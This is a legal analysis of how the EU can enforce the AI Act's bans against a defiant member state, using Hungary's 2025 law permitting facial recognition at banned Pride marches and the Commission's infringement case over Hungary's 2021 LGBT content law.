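# Enforcing the EU's AI Prohibitions Against a Member State That Defies Them

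## What the AI Act bans and who can act against a state that breaks the ban

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act puts few or no duties on most AI systems and detailed requirements on those it classes as high-risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, including most live facial recognition by police.

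Member states do most of the enforcing, each through authorities it appoints itself. This is awkward when a state's own police or ministries break the ban. The Act contains no special procedure against a government, so the EU has to use its general means of dealing with states that break its law. Those means are older than the Act, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from disputes unrelated to AI.

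### Why an EU regulation binds a state that dislikes it

The AI Act is a regulation, a form of EU legislation that is, in the standard wording, "directly applicable in all Member States". Its bans therefore became law in Hungary and the Czech Republic on the day they began to apply, without a vote in either parliament. A directive, the other main form, would have set a result and left each state to pass its own law to reach it.

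EU law prevails over conflicting national law, a principle known as primacy. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, established it in *Costa v ENEL* (1964), reasoning that common rules would be worth little if any state could override them with a later statute. In *Simmenthal* (1978), it held that every national court must refuse to apply a conflicting national provision, without waiting for parliament to repeal it or a constitutional court to strike it down. The provision still remains on the statute book, and officials can go on using it until someone stops them.

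A private person can also invoke an EU rule before a national court if the rule is clear and unconditional enough for a judge to apply as it stands. This doctrine, known as direct effect, goes back to *Van Gend en Loos* (1963). Flat prohibitions are among the rules most likely to meet this test. According to the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* (2 December 2026), individuals and organisations can complain to an authority about the newest bans or enforce them directly in court. The older bans in Article 5 have the same form, so the same should hold for them.

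Four institutions matter here. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and checks that states obey them; it can take a state to court. The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the national governments. The European Parliament consists of members whom voters elect directly. Council and Parliament together adopt most laws. The Court of Justice decides cases against states and answers questions about EU law from national judges, and its rulings bind the states. (The European Council, confusingly, is a different body: the summit of national leaders. It makes no laws but has a part in the Article 7 procedure.)

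The 2026 amendment of the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is an example of EU lawmaking. The Commission proposed it in 2025, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council agreed on 29 June. The law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

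### The prohibited practices

The European Commission's *AI Act*, its web page on the law, lists nine:

1. harmful manipulation and deception
2. exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty
3. social scoring
4. predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
5. building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage
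6. emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons
7. sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
8. real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces
9. generating intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The Digital Omnibus added the last of these, which has applied since 2 December 2026. This ban covers a system's maker if the system is intended to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result that the maker has not taken reasonable measures to prevent. A user breaks the ban only by using the system in order to produce such material.

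### Live facial recognition: Article 5(1)(h)

Most of the bans cover both selling and using a system, but the ban on live recognition covers only its use for law enforcement. A company can therefore sell the cameras and software without breaching it. Only a police force, or a body acting for one, can breach this ban, so it is the most likely to set the EU against a member state.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only if a use meets four conditions: it must be remote biometric identification, in real time, in a publicly accessible space, and for law enforcement. The text of the Act published by the Council of the EU defines these terms. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Unlocking a phone with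 one's face does not count. A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, including streets, squares and stadiums that sell tickets. Law enforcement includes preventing crime and guarding against threats to public security.

"Real-time" is the hardest of the four. Article 3(42) defines a real-time system as one in which the capture of the data, the comparison and the identification happen "without a significant delay". The definition includes short delays, so that police cannot escape the ban by briefly holding back footage. Recital 17 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) adds that such systems use "live" or "near-live" material. Any other remote system counts as "post", meaning identification after the fact. The Act does not define "significant" in minutes or hours. The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February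 2025, but *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that they are non-binding. Only the Court of Justice can settle which delays are significant, and Hungary's 2025 law on facial recognition at banned Pride marches is a borderline case.

The legislators gave their reasons in recital 32. Live recognition can affect the private life of a large part of the population, create "a feeling of constant surveillance", and deter people from exercising their freedom of assembly. Its errors can have discriminatory effects, and police who act on a match within moments have little chance to correct a mistake.

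Article 5(1)(h) has three exceptions. Police may use live recognition where it is strictly necessary for:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II of the Act, such as terrorism, murder or rape, if national law punishes the offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

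Under these exceptions, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, not to scan a crowd generally to see who is in it. They must weigh the harm they hope to prevent against the consequences for everyone the cameras capture. They must also complete an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they can register it later.

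Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority may approve the use only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people covered. In a genuine emergency, police may start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. No authority may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on a match from the system.

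The exceptions apply only in a state that has passed a law allowing them. Under Article 5(5), each state chooses whether to allow live recognition at all, and for which of the three purposes. A state that allows it must lay down detailed rules on authorisation and supervision, and notify the Commission of them within 30 days of adopting them. A state may also be stricter than the Act. In a state with no such law, the ban is complete, so a judge needs no national legislation to apply it.

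Police must also report each use of live recognition to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. Both authorities send yearly reports to the Commission, including how many authorisations were sought and with what result, and the Commission publishes a yearly summary. The weakness is that the information comes from the police, and a force that ignores the ban is unlikely to report that it has done so. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Digital Omnibus changed none of these provisions on live recognition.

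Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU law on policing and criminal justice. According to recitals 40 and 41, the live-recognition ban and Article 26(10), the rule on identification after the fact, do not bind them in those areas.

### Identification after the fact: Article 26(10)

If police film a demonstration and run the faces through a database the following week, Article 5(1)(h) does not apply. The software is a high-risk system, and Article 26(10), which is looser, governs its use. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person can request authorisation beforehand or up to 48 hours afterwards, without having to show urgency. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts linked directly to the offence. Article 26(10) has no list of serious crimes or four-year threshold, and it does not require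 the state to pass a special law first.

Each use must still be necessary for investigating a specific offence, and police may not use such systems in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. They must also record each use in the police file. But a government that wants to identify people at a protest has an incentive to argue that its system works with a delay.

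### When the rules began to apply

Article 113 of the Act, as amended in 2026, brings its parts into application at different times.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Article 5 bans, except the one added in 2026 | 2 February 2025 |
| Penalties for companies; duty to appoint national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Supervisory powers; right to complain to an authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
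| Article 26(10) on identification after the fact | 2 December 2027 |

Accounts of when enforcement began differ because the penalties and the enforcement powers apply from different dates. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, which is when the penalties began to apply under Article 113(b). The Digital Omnibus did not change that date. The chapter on market surveillance, which gives authorities their powers under the Act to investigate and order corrections, has no date of its own, so it follows the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. For a year, the Act therefore provided for fines without the investigative powers that authorities would normally use before imposing them. Courts could still apply the bans themselves from February 2025, when they took effect. About a year later, the Forum knew of no announced enforcement action on any of them.

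The delay shown in the last row of the table may be longer for systems already in use. The Digital Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under those duties only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that already runs face-search software may therefore have until 2030 before Article 26(10) binds it. Until then, the main EU constraint is the 2016 directive on police data, which allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary.

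### A company in breach and a state in breach

If an employer installs emotion recognition in its offices, the national market surveillance authority can investigate and order it to stop. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The employer does not appoint the authority or set its budget, and it cannot change the law that gives the authority its powers.

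If an interior ministry orders its police to run live facial recognition on a demonstration, the supervisor is again a national authority, but the ministry's own government may have chosen the authority's head and may fund it. Each state also decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined, and a fine may do little more than move money between public accounts. The government can also claim that the operation concerns national security, which the Act excludes.

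The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems, cannot easily step in either. Its exclusive powers over AI systems cover an organisation that uses a system only if that organisation is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. Recital 31 of the Digital Omnibus leaves all other users to national supervision, including police forces that buy their software from a vendor.

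The remaining instruments exist apart from the Act or work inside the state. The Commission can bring an infringement action under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The action begins with formal letters to the government and can end in a judgment that the state has broken EU law. While the case is pending, the Court of Justice can order interim measures, such as suspending the national law. If the state disobeys, the Court can impose a lump sum or a daily penalty payment, and the Commission can collect an unpaid sum by offset, deducting it from EU money due to that state. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the other governments can suspend the voting rights of a state that seriously and persistently breaches the EU's basic values. Conditionality rules let the EU withhold funds until a state meets legal conditions. National regulators can investigate the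 police and order them to stop, as far as the regulators' independence and powers allow. Anyone affected by the surveillance can ask a national court to apply Article 5 of the Act and set aside the conflicting national law, and that court can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

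## Hungary's 2025 law on facial recognition at Pride marches

On 17 March 2025, six weeks after the AI Act's first bans began to apply, six members of the Hungarian parliament from Viktor Orbán's governing parties, Fidesz and the Christian Democrats, filed a bill to change the law on public assemblies. Parliament adopted it the next day without public consultation, and the official gazette published it that evening as Act III of 2025. Its main target was Budapest Pride, the annual march for LGBT rights, due on 28 June.

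### What Act III changed

*2025. évi III. törvény* (Magyar Közlöny, 2025) amends three older laws. A new section 13/A in the law on assemblies prohibits any assembly that breaches Hungary's 2021 ban on showing minors material that portrays or promotes homosexuality or gender change. It also prohibits any assembly that merely displays an "essential element" of such material. The police must forbid a notified assembly if they can reasonably assume that section 13/A prohibits it.

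Act III added a new offence to Hungary's law on petty offences, which covers minor breaches, such as jaywalking, that are not crimes. An organiser commits it by circumventing the law to hold a banned assembly. A participant commits it by coming in response to a call and staying after police at the scene have expressly said that the assembly is banned. Act III sets no amount for the fine; under the general rules the maximum was 200,000 forints, about €500. Offenders cannot do community service instead, and the state cannot convert an unpaid fine into detention. The tax office collects the fine, and the money goes to child protection. Another rule introduced in 2025 lets the tax office collect after thirty days even if the person has appealed, according to *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and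 other civil society groups.

The third law is the Facial Image Analysis Act of 2015, which governs the state's face-matching system. Until April 2025, police could use automated matching only for crimes and for petty offences that carried a possible sentence of detention. Act III removed the detention requirement, making matching available for every petty offence. Police needed this change to use the system against people at Pride, because the new offence carried only a fine.

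Changes to the Facial Image Analysis Act extended the use of facial recognition by broadening the stated purpose of the face register and deleting the words about detention from a heading. The new matching clause in the petty offences law replaced an older one with essentially the same content, as judges were told on the Hungarian courts' website (birosag.hu, 2025). Act III also lets the authorities submit any facial image "available to" them, as well as those they record themselves. That wording does not exclude press photographs or pictures from social media.

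The bill changed overnight. The version filed, translated as *Amending Act LV of 2018 on the right of assembly* (Hungarian National Assembly, 2025), would have taken effect the day after publication. The adopted text delayed the assembly ban, the new offence and the face-matching rules until 15 April. But it added a clause, in force from 19 March, that let organisers notify police of an assembly at most one month ahead, instead of three. Organisers of a march on 28 June therefore had to wait until late May to learn whether police would forbid it, which left them about four weeks to go to court.

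### How the face matching works

The most detailed account of the system is *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. It relies on statutes and decrees because the police had published little about their practice.

The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences keeps a national face register. Offices that hold identity card, passport and driving licence photos send them to the institute, as do the offices that keep criminal and asylum records. The institute converts each photo into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face, and deletes the photo. It stores the template with a connection code that links it to the record in the original database. Nearly every adult has an identity card, passport or driving licence, so police can search the register for people who have never been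 suspected of anything.

There are two ways to search. In the standard procedure, an authority sends an image to the institute, where experts compare it with the register. They can view the original pictures of likely candidates, and they report a match only if two of them independently identify the same person.

Petty offences come under a second procedure, which the law calls automatic comparison. An officer connects directly to the institute's system and submits a still image. The software converts it into a template and returns the connection codes of the five closest faces in the register. The police then request the corresponding pictures and decide which of the five, if any, shows the person they want. Most of the pictures show someone else, unless several of the codes lead to the same person's documents. This check is weaker than the one in the first procedure because no outside expert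 has to confirm the police's choice.

EDRi understood that the images from demonstrations would be stills from the video police routinely record there. It also believed that police could open a petty offence case on the spot and already had a working connection to the system during a march. It could not confirm either point and filed a freedom of information request. Neither the law nor EDRi's analysis specifies how long a result would take. The comparison is automatic and needs no expert, so the procedure seems to allow a result within minutes, but the legal dispute depends on how long police would actually have taken.

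### The case that the matching is "real-time"

EDRi and its partners argued that Act III permitted the kind of live recognition that Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans. The Commission replied that this depended on whether police used the technology live or retrospectively.

The argument for a breach starts from the Act's definition of "real-time", which covers short delays as well as instant identification. EDRi reasons that a system includes every step from filming a person to identifying them. If an officer films a marcher, submits a frame and learns the marcher's identity while she is still in the crowd, the result is the same as with a camera that recognises faces automatically. On this view, the definition was written to disregard technical details such as the still image and the manual step.

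Under recital 17 of the Act, the length of the delay before identification matters more than the format of the image. The recital counts "near-live" material as real-time and describes identification after the fact as coming "only after a significant delay". It also describes identification after the fact as using pictures or footage "generated before the use of the system", which supports putting any photograph that an officer uploads in that category, since it existed before the upload. Taken by itself, though, this phrase would exempt every system that stores footage for a second before comparing it.

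The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are the only official guidance on how long a delay must be to count as significant. Paragraph 310 calls for a case-by-case assessment and adds that a delay is significant "at least" once the person has probably left "the place" where police captured the data. A second analysis, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, by Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, restates this as if every shorter delay were real-time. The guidelines do not go that far, because "at least" leaves open whether a shorter delay could also be significant.

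The test is also hard to apply to a march, because "the place" could mean either the spot where the camera filmed someone or the march itself. If police film a woman at three o'clock and identify her at twenty past, when she is still marching but several streets further on, she has left the place only on the first reading, which would make the delay significant. No court has decided between the two readings, but the second suits the purpose of the ban better, since police could still pick her out and stop her, and recital 32 gives the deterrent effect on assemblies as a reason for the ban.

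A match the next morning would be after the fact on any reading. The same officer using the same software and register could therefore be making a real-time identification or one after the fact, depending on when the search is run. EDRi relies instead on capability, arguing that the system can identify a marcher almost at once and that Hungarian law does not tell police to wait until the march is over. But most face-search software compares faces quickly, and if that ability were enough, nearly all of it would be banned. Article 26(10), the rule on identification after the fact, would then have almost nothing left to regulate. The Commission's answer is the better reading of the Act on this point.

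Act III is unclear about how police would have used the system. They could have fined people without live recognition by filming those who stayed after the warning, searching for their faces during the following week, and sending the fines by post. But the Act also refers to on-the-spot fines, which an officer can impose only after establishing the person's identity. Usually the officer would ask for an identity card, but automatic comparison is also available for identity checks. If an officer stops someone and photographs them openly at close range, it is doubtful whether this counts as "remote" identification.

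A state can also breach EU law by keeping a contrary provision on its books, even if officials do not apply it. The Court of Justice decided this in *Commission v France* (1974), about a nationality rule for ships' crews that France said it had stopped enforcing against citizens of other member states. That rule openly contradicted EU law, whereas Act III does not mention live use, and police can apply its matching provisions lawfully by waiting. The Commission would have had to persuade the Court that a state must expressly exclude live use when it gives its police a tool capable of it. That is arguable, given how much detail Article 5(5) demands from a state that wants to allow live recognition, but the argument would have been new and its result uncertain.

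### Petty offences as law enforcement

Hungary had another possible defence, that Article 5(1)(h) did not apply. The article covers use for law enforcement, which the Act defines mainly in terms of criminal offences, and staying at a banned march is only a petty offence in Hungarian law.

This defence is weak. The Court of Justice decides whether an offence is criminal by considering its classification in national law, its nature and the nature of the penalty, so a state's own label is not decisive. In 2021 it treated Latvian traffic offences as criminal for the purposes of data protection law, although Latvia classed them as administrative. A fine meant to punish also suggests that an offence is criminal. EDRi adds that Hungary's own data protection statute counts the handling of petty offences as law enforcement. Organising a banned assembly is a crime under the Hungarian Criminal Code,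 punishable by up to one year in prison, and the same footage would capture organisers and participants together. If the defence succeeded, the AI Act would give people suspected of petty offences less protection than people suspected of serious crimes.

None of the three exceptions to the ban could have applied to Hungary either. Attending Pride has nothing to do with missing persons or terrorism, and a maximum sentence of one year is far below the four years the AI Act requires for a suspect search. Act III also does not require a judge or an independent authority to approve each search. If police had used the system live, they would clearly have breached the AI Act.

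### The rules that apply if the matching came later

If the matching had been found to be retrospective, it would have fallen almost entirely outside the AI Act, because Article 26(10), which covers retrospective use, did not yet apply in June 2025 and still does not. Until it does, the Commission's distinction between live and retrospective use determines whether the matching is completely banned or subject to no specific rule in the Act.

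Other European law still applied. Police had to meet the strict necessity test in the 2016 directive on police data and, because they were acting under that directive, respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Simon and colleagues use both to argue that matching faces for every petty offence is hard to describe as strictly necessary. They also cite guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, where national data protection authorities cooperate, that treat any processing of biometric data as a serious interference in itself.

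The best precedent against the Hungarian law is *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. It is not an EU court, but its case law guides how the Charter is read. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the protest online, used facial recognition to identify him and, apparently, used live recognition to find him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. The European Court found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester violated his right to private life. It did not need to decide whether the identification was live. The offence was also about as minor as the one in Act III, so the case fits Hungary more closely than anything in the text of the AI Act.

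This argument would probably have given the Commission a safer case than Article 5 did, because it works whether the delay is a minute or a week. But it would not have tested the AI Act's ban, and a flat prohibition deters because it applies without any argument about proportionality.

### The Hungarian government's defence

The government defended the law as child protection. The bill's sponsors wrote in the explanation attached to it that only assemblies that respect children's right to proper physical, mental and moral development should take place in Hungary. The official reasons published in Magyar Közlöny repeat this. *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports the same purpose for the fifteenth amendment to the constitution, which parliament passed in April 2025 to give the ban a stronger legal basis.

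The sponsors also argued that the new offence was fair to participants, because the police would tell people who came in good faith that the march was banned, and they could then leave without a penalty. The sponsors described the face-matching provisions only as a way to identify unknown suspects, along with some "legal technical clarifications". They did not mention the AI Act in their explanation, although its bans had been in force since 2 February. Nor did they explain why an offence punishable only by a fine needed a search of the national face register.

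Simon and colleagues answer the child protection argument with a June 2025 opinion on the 2021 content law by an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice. She concluded that the law pursued no legitimate general interest that could justify its interference with fundamental rights. If she is right, a ban on assemblies for breaching that law also fails, and there is no need to weigh benefits to children against the burden on marchers. The European Court of Human Rights had already rejected bans on Pride marches, and the argument that minors needed protection from them, in *Alekseyev v. Russia* (2010).

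Hungary had a better defence of its face matching than the one the sponsors gave. It could have pointed out that the system compares single still images at an officer's request, that it had existed for years, and that the AI Act regulates but does not prohibit searching for a suspect after an offence. The Commission's own distinction allowed this argument.

### The Commission's response

Journalists and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) raised the AI Act within days of the vote. Commission spokespeople answered that the legality of the facial recognition depended on whether Hungary would use it live or after the fact. In April 2025 the European Parliament debated the law in plenary. The Commission also put questions to the Hungarian government and replied to MEPs who asked in writing what the Commission intended to do. None of this produced a public finding on whether Hungary had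 broken the AI Act.

EDRi and other civil society groups sent their legal analysis to Brussels and asked the AI Office to find out from Hungary under what conditions police may use the system, how and how quickly they connect to it, and what the institute's experts do. The groups expected little from their own freedom of information request, given the government's record on transparency. They wrote before the Budapest march in June and raised the issue again before Pécs Pride, a smaller march in southern Hungary, in October.

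Their request went to an office that does not supervise national police forces. The Commission as a whole could ask Hungary for information while preparing an infringement action, and states have a general duty under the treaties to cooperate. In June 2025, however, the ban was in force but no national authority yet had powers under the AI Act to supervise compliance.

The Commission also had little time, with only 102 days between the adoption of Act III and the Budapest march. It normally gives a government two months to answer a letter of formal notice, which only opens the procedure, then about two more months to comply with a second letter before it can go to court. It can shorten these periods in urgent cases, and the Court can order interim measures once a case is before it. To stop the law before 28 June, the Commission would have had to decide within weeks that it had a case, based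 on facts that the Hungarian police held. Three days before the march, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called on the Hungarian authorities to let it go ahead, but her appeal had no legal force.

The Commission has announced no infringement action under the AI Act over Act III, either before the march or since. In June 2026, the Magyar Helsinki Bizottság and its partners urged Hungary's new parliament to repeal Act III. They based Hungary's duty to drop the assembly ban on an April 2026 Court of Justice judgment about the 2021 content law, but on facial recognition they referred only to "expectations" arising from EU law. They would probably have cited an AI Act case against Hungary if there had been one.

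The Commission's caution had a sound legal basis, since whether the Act prohibits facial recognition depends on how it is used. But as a result, Hungary faced no consequences for leaving its intended use unclear. A government that publishes no rules on when faces will be matched can threaten marchers with facial recognition in advance and still argue afterwards that any matching was retrospective. People decide whether to attend before the march, when there is not yet any use for the Commission to assess.

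### The marches and the prosecutions

Police banned the Budapest march, and Hungary's supreme court upheld the bans that came before it. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the march a municipal event, which in the city's view needed no police approval. The march took place on 28 June 2025, and *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026) reports that an estimated quarter of a million people took part. Police did not intervene and later announced that they would take no action against participants.

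The threat of fines and face matching did not keep the crowd away, and may have made it larger, since many people came to protest against the ban itself. Turnout is a poor measure of deterrence, though, because it doesn't count people who stayed at home for fear of being identified. A teacher or civil servant who could lose their job may have judged the risk differently from the average marcher.

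There is no public evidence that police ran marchers' faces through the register. Participants would normally have learned of a match when they were fined, and nobody was fined for attending. Police could still have run searches, since an officer can query the system without telling the person in the picture. EDRi notes that only authorised staff with unique identifiers may request a facial analysis, so a regulator with access to the institute's records should be able to find out who made requests in late June 2025 and when.

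Those times would also show whether any matching was live, so the facts the Commission's answer depended on may still exist. Obtaining them would require a body that has the power to request them and is willing to use it.

The authorities pursued organisers instead. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Karácsony, the mayor of Budapest, over the Budapest march and sought a fine. In February they charged the organiser of Pécs Pride, which had also gone ahead despite a police ban. Criminal proceedings were much more serious for these individuals than a petty offence fine, and they did not depend on facial recognition because the defendants' identities were already known. The AI Act's ban on live recognition therefore could not have protected the people the state prosecuted.

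Even members of the government seem to have accepted that the law had failed in practice. A bill to repeal Act III, filed in the Hungarian National Assembly while Orbán's ministers were still in office, described the Act's restrictions as unenforceable and rejected by society. It cited János Lázár, one of those ministers, who had acknowledged that the law was difficult to enforce and insisted that nobody wanted to restrict the right of assembly. Parliament did not pass the bill, and the prosecutions continued.

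The authorities dropped the proceedings against the organisers after Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 2026 election and took office in May, as Robson reports. On 9 June, according to RTL.hu's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), Magyar argued that the 2025 march could have gone ahead under the existing rules, because police could have decided not to forbid it. He was willing to amend the law if professional bodies or civil society groups thought it necessary.

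Later events partly supported his view. Vatai (2026), in *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”*, reports that police found no reason to ban the Budapest march of 27 June 2026, although the provisions directed against Pride were still in force. The march took place without restrictions. But the legal position had changed since the year before. The Court of Justice had ruled in April that the content law broke EU law, and Hegyi (2026), in *A tiltakozás alapjog!*, a paper for the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ), considers that this judgment had left the assembly ban without substance. In 2025 the police had no such ruling to rely on, and the government wanted the march banned.

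### The face-matching rule after the change of government

Allowing the march did not change the face-matching rule, and in June 2026 police could still use automated matching against anyone suspected of any petty offence. According to Hegyi, when demonstrations other than Pride run past their notified time or place, police often respond with identity checks and petty offence cases, for instance over traffic rules, and they can use facial recognition to open such cases against peaceful protesters. A government can therefore make people worry about being recognised at a march without banning it.

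Campaigners differed somewhat on what should replace the rule. The Magyar Helsinki Bizottság and its partners wanted parliament to immediately restore the limits that applied before Act III, then hold a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify facial recognition. Hungary had not held one even when it first introduced the technology. Hegyi proposed letting police use facial recognition at demonstrations only to identify people who commit violence. Restoring the limits from before April 2025 would not meet his standard, because police could still search for people suspected of non-violent offences that carry detention.

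On 13 October 2026, parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from the 2021 content law (Euronews, *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law*, 2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), the new text restricts only material that can seriously impair a child's development. This should remove most of the assembly ban's remaining force, because the ban relies on the child protection rules to define which assemblies are forbidden.

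The face-matching rule does not depend on them. It applies to all petty offences, so it would stay in force after the change unless parliament repealed it separately. Reports of the October vote mention no such repeal, and it is unclear whether parliament has changed the rule since June.

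## Hungary's 2021 law on LGBT content: an infringement action from start to finish

The child protection rules behind the Pride ban date from Act LXXIX of 2021. The Commission challenged that law in Case C-769/22, which went through every stage of an infringement action. The judgment came four years and ten months after the law was adopted. An action against a state for breaching Article 5 of the AI Act would follow the same steps, although this case did not involve AI.

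On 25 May 2021, two members of parliament filed a bill on convicted paedophiles. A committee added provisions on homosexuality and gender identity on 10 June, and parliament adopted the bill five days later. The law amended the acts on child protection, advertising, media and schools to restrict minors' access to content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity different from the sex assigned at birth. Broadcasters, for instance, could show such programmes only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., as Río Santos (2026) describes in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*. Hungary already restricted minors' access to pornography, so the additions applied to depictions of ordinary gay and transgender life, as the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, pointed out in *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta* (2025).

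Her opinion gives the dates of most steps in the case. *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, adds the date the Commission decided to go to court. Agence Europe's *European Commission details to Hungarian government its "legal concerns"* reports the informal letter.

| Step | Date | Days since the step above | Who set the pace |
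|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts the law | 15 June 2021 | – | Hungary |
| Informal letter | 23 June 2021 | 8 | Commission |
| Letter of formal notice | 15 July 2021 | 22 | Commission |
| Hungary's reply | 15 September 2021 | 62 | Hungary, within a deadline |
| Reasoned opinion | 2 December 2021 | 78 | Commission |
| Hungary's reply | 2 February 2022 | 62 | Hungary, within a deadline |
| Decision to refer | 15 July 2022 | 163 | Commission |
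| Application filed | 19 December 2022 | 157 | Commission |
| Last main written pleading | 31 May 2023 | 163 | Court |
| Hungary's answer to the interveners | 18 January 2024 | 232 | Court |
| Hearing | 19 November 2024 | 306 | Court |
| Advocate General's opinion | 5 June 2025 | 198 | Court |
| Judgment | 21 April 2026 | 320 | Court |

### The stages the Commission controls

The Commission usually starts informally, after its own checks or a complaint. In this case, two commissioners, Thierry Breton and Didier Reynders, wrote to Hungary's justice minister. They accepted the aim of protecting children from paedophilia but listed the EU rules they thought the law broke, including Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which sets out the Union's values. By then, seventeen governments had signed a declaration urging the Commission to use every legal tool it had.

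The infringement procedure formally begins with a letter of formal notice, in which the Commission describes the suspected breach and asks the government to respond, usually within two months. The Commission sent Hungary this letter only thirty days after the vote in Budapest. It could act that quickly because the suspected breach was in a published text and because, as Agence Europe reported, the notice essentially repeated the June letter. Hungary denied any breach.

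In the second letter, the reasoned opinion, the Commission explains why it considers the state to be in breach and sets a last deadline for compliance, again usually two months. The Commission cannot add new complaints when it later goes to court, and the Court judges the state's conduct at the time the deadline expired. For Hungary that was early February 2022, so the case did not cover the Pride ban of 2025.

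If the state still does not comply, the Commission may refer it to the Court. Most cases end before this point, according to the European Commission's web page *Infringement procedure*. The Commission decides whether and when to sue, and no complainant can force it to. Another member state may also sue under Article 259 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, but governments very rarely do. The Commission announced its decision to refer Hungary exactly a year after the formal notice, then took five more months to file the application. The announcement has no legal effect, because the case begins only with the filing.

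The Commission filed its case 522 days after sending the formal notice. Hungary took 124 of those days to answer the Commission's two letters. The Commission took the other 398, and it could have shortened that time without any change in the law.

### The stages the Court controls

Once the Commission files the case, the Court sets the timetable. In the written stage, the defendant files a defence, the Commission replies, and the defendant answers with a rejoinder. Hungary and the Commission completed this exchange in less than six months.

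Other states and EU institutions can intervene in support of either side. Sixteen states and the European Parliament supported the Commission, and none supported Hungary. Río Santos calls this the most supporters any infringement action has drawn. The states were largely those that had signed the 2021 declaration, but Italy, Cyprus, Latvia and Lithuania had signed and stayed out of the case, while Malta, Portugal and Slovenia joined it without having signed. The interventions showed Hungary's isolation, but they also lengthened the written stage. The Court's president admitted the last of the interveners in June 2023, and Hungary did not file its answer to them until January 2024.

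The Court then heard the parties in person. It sat as the Full Court, with all its judges, which it does only for exceptionally important cases. When asked why it had added a claim about values to its other complaints, the Commission said it had found "something more" in this case than a series of separate breaches.

Advocate General Ćapeta delivered a non-binding opinion in June 2025, and the judges then deliberated for more than ten months. The case spent 1,219 days before the Court, more than two-thirds of the time between the law's adoption and the judgment. Ćapeta's account of the proceedings includes no request for interim measures, and the law remained in force throughout.

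### What the Court found

The Court upheld all the Commission's complaints. *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (CJEU, 2026), the Court's own summary of its rulings, sets out the reasoning, which starts with the internal market. The dispute was about discrimination, but the Charter binds states only when they apply EU law, so the Commission first had to show that EU law covered the subject.

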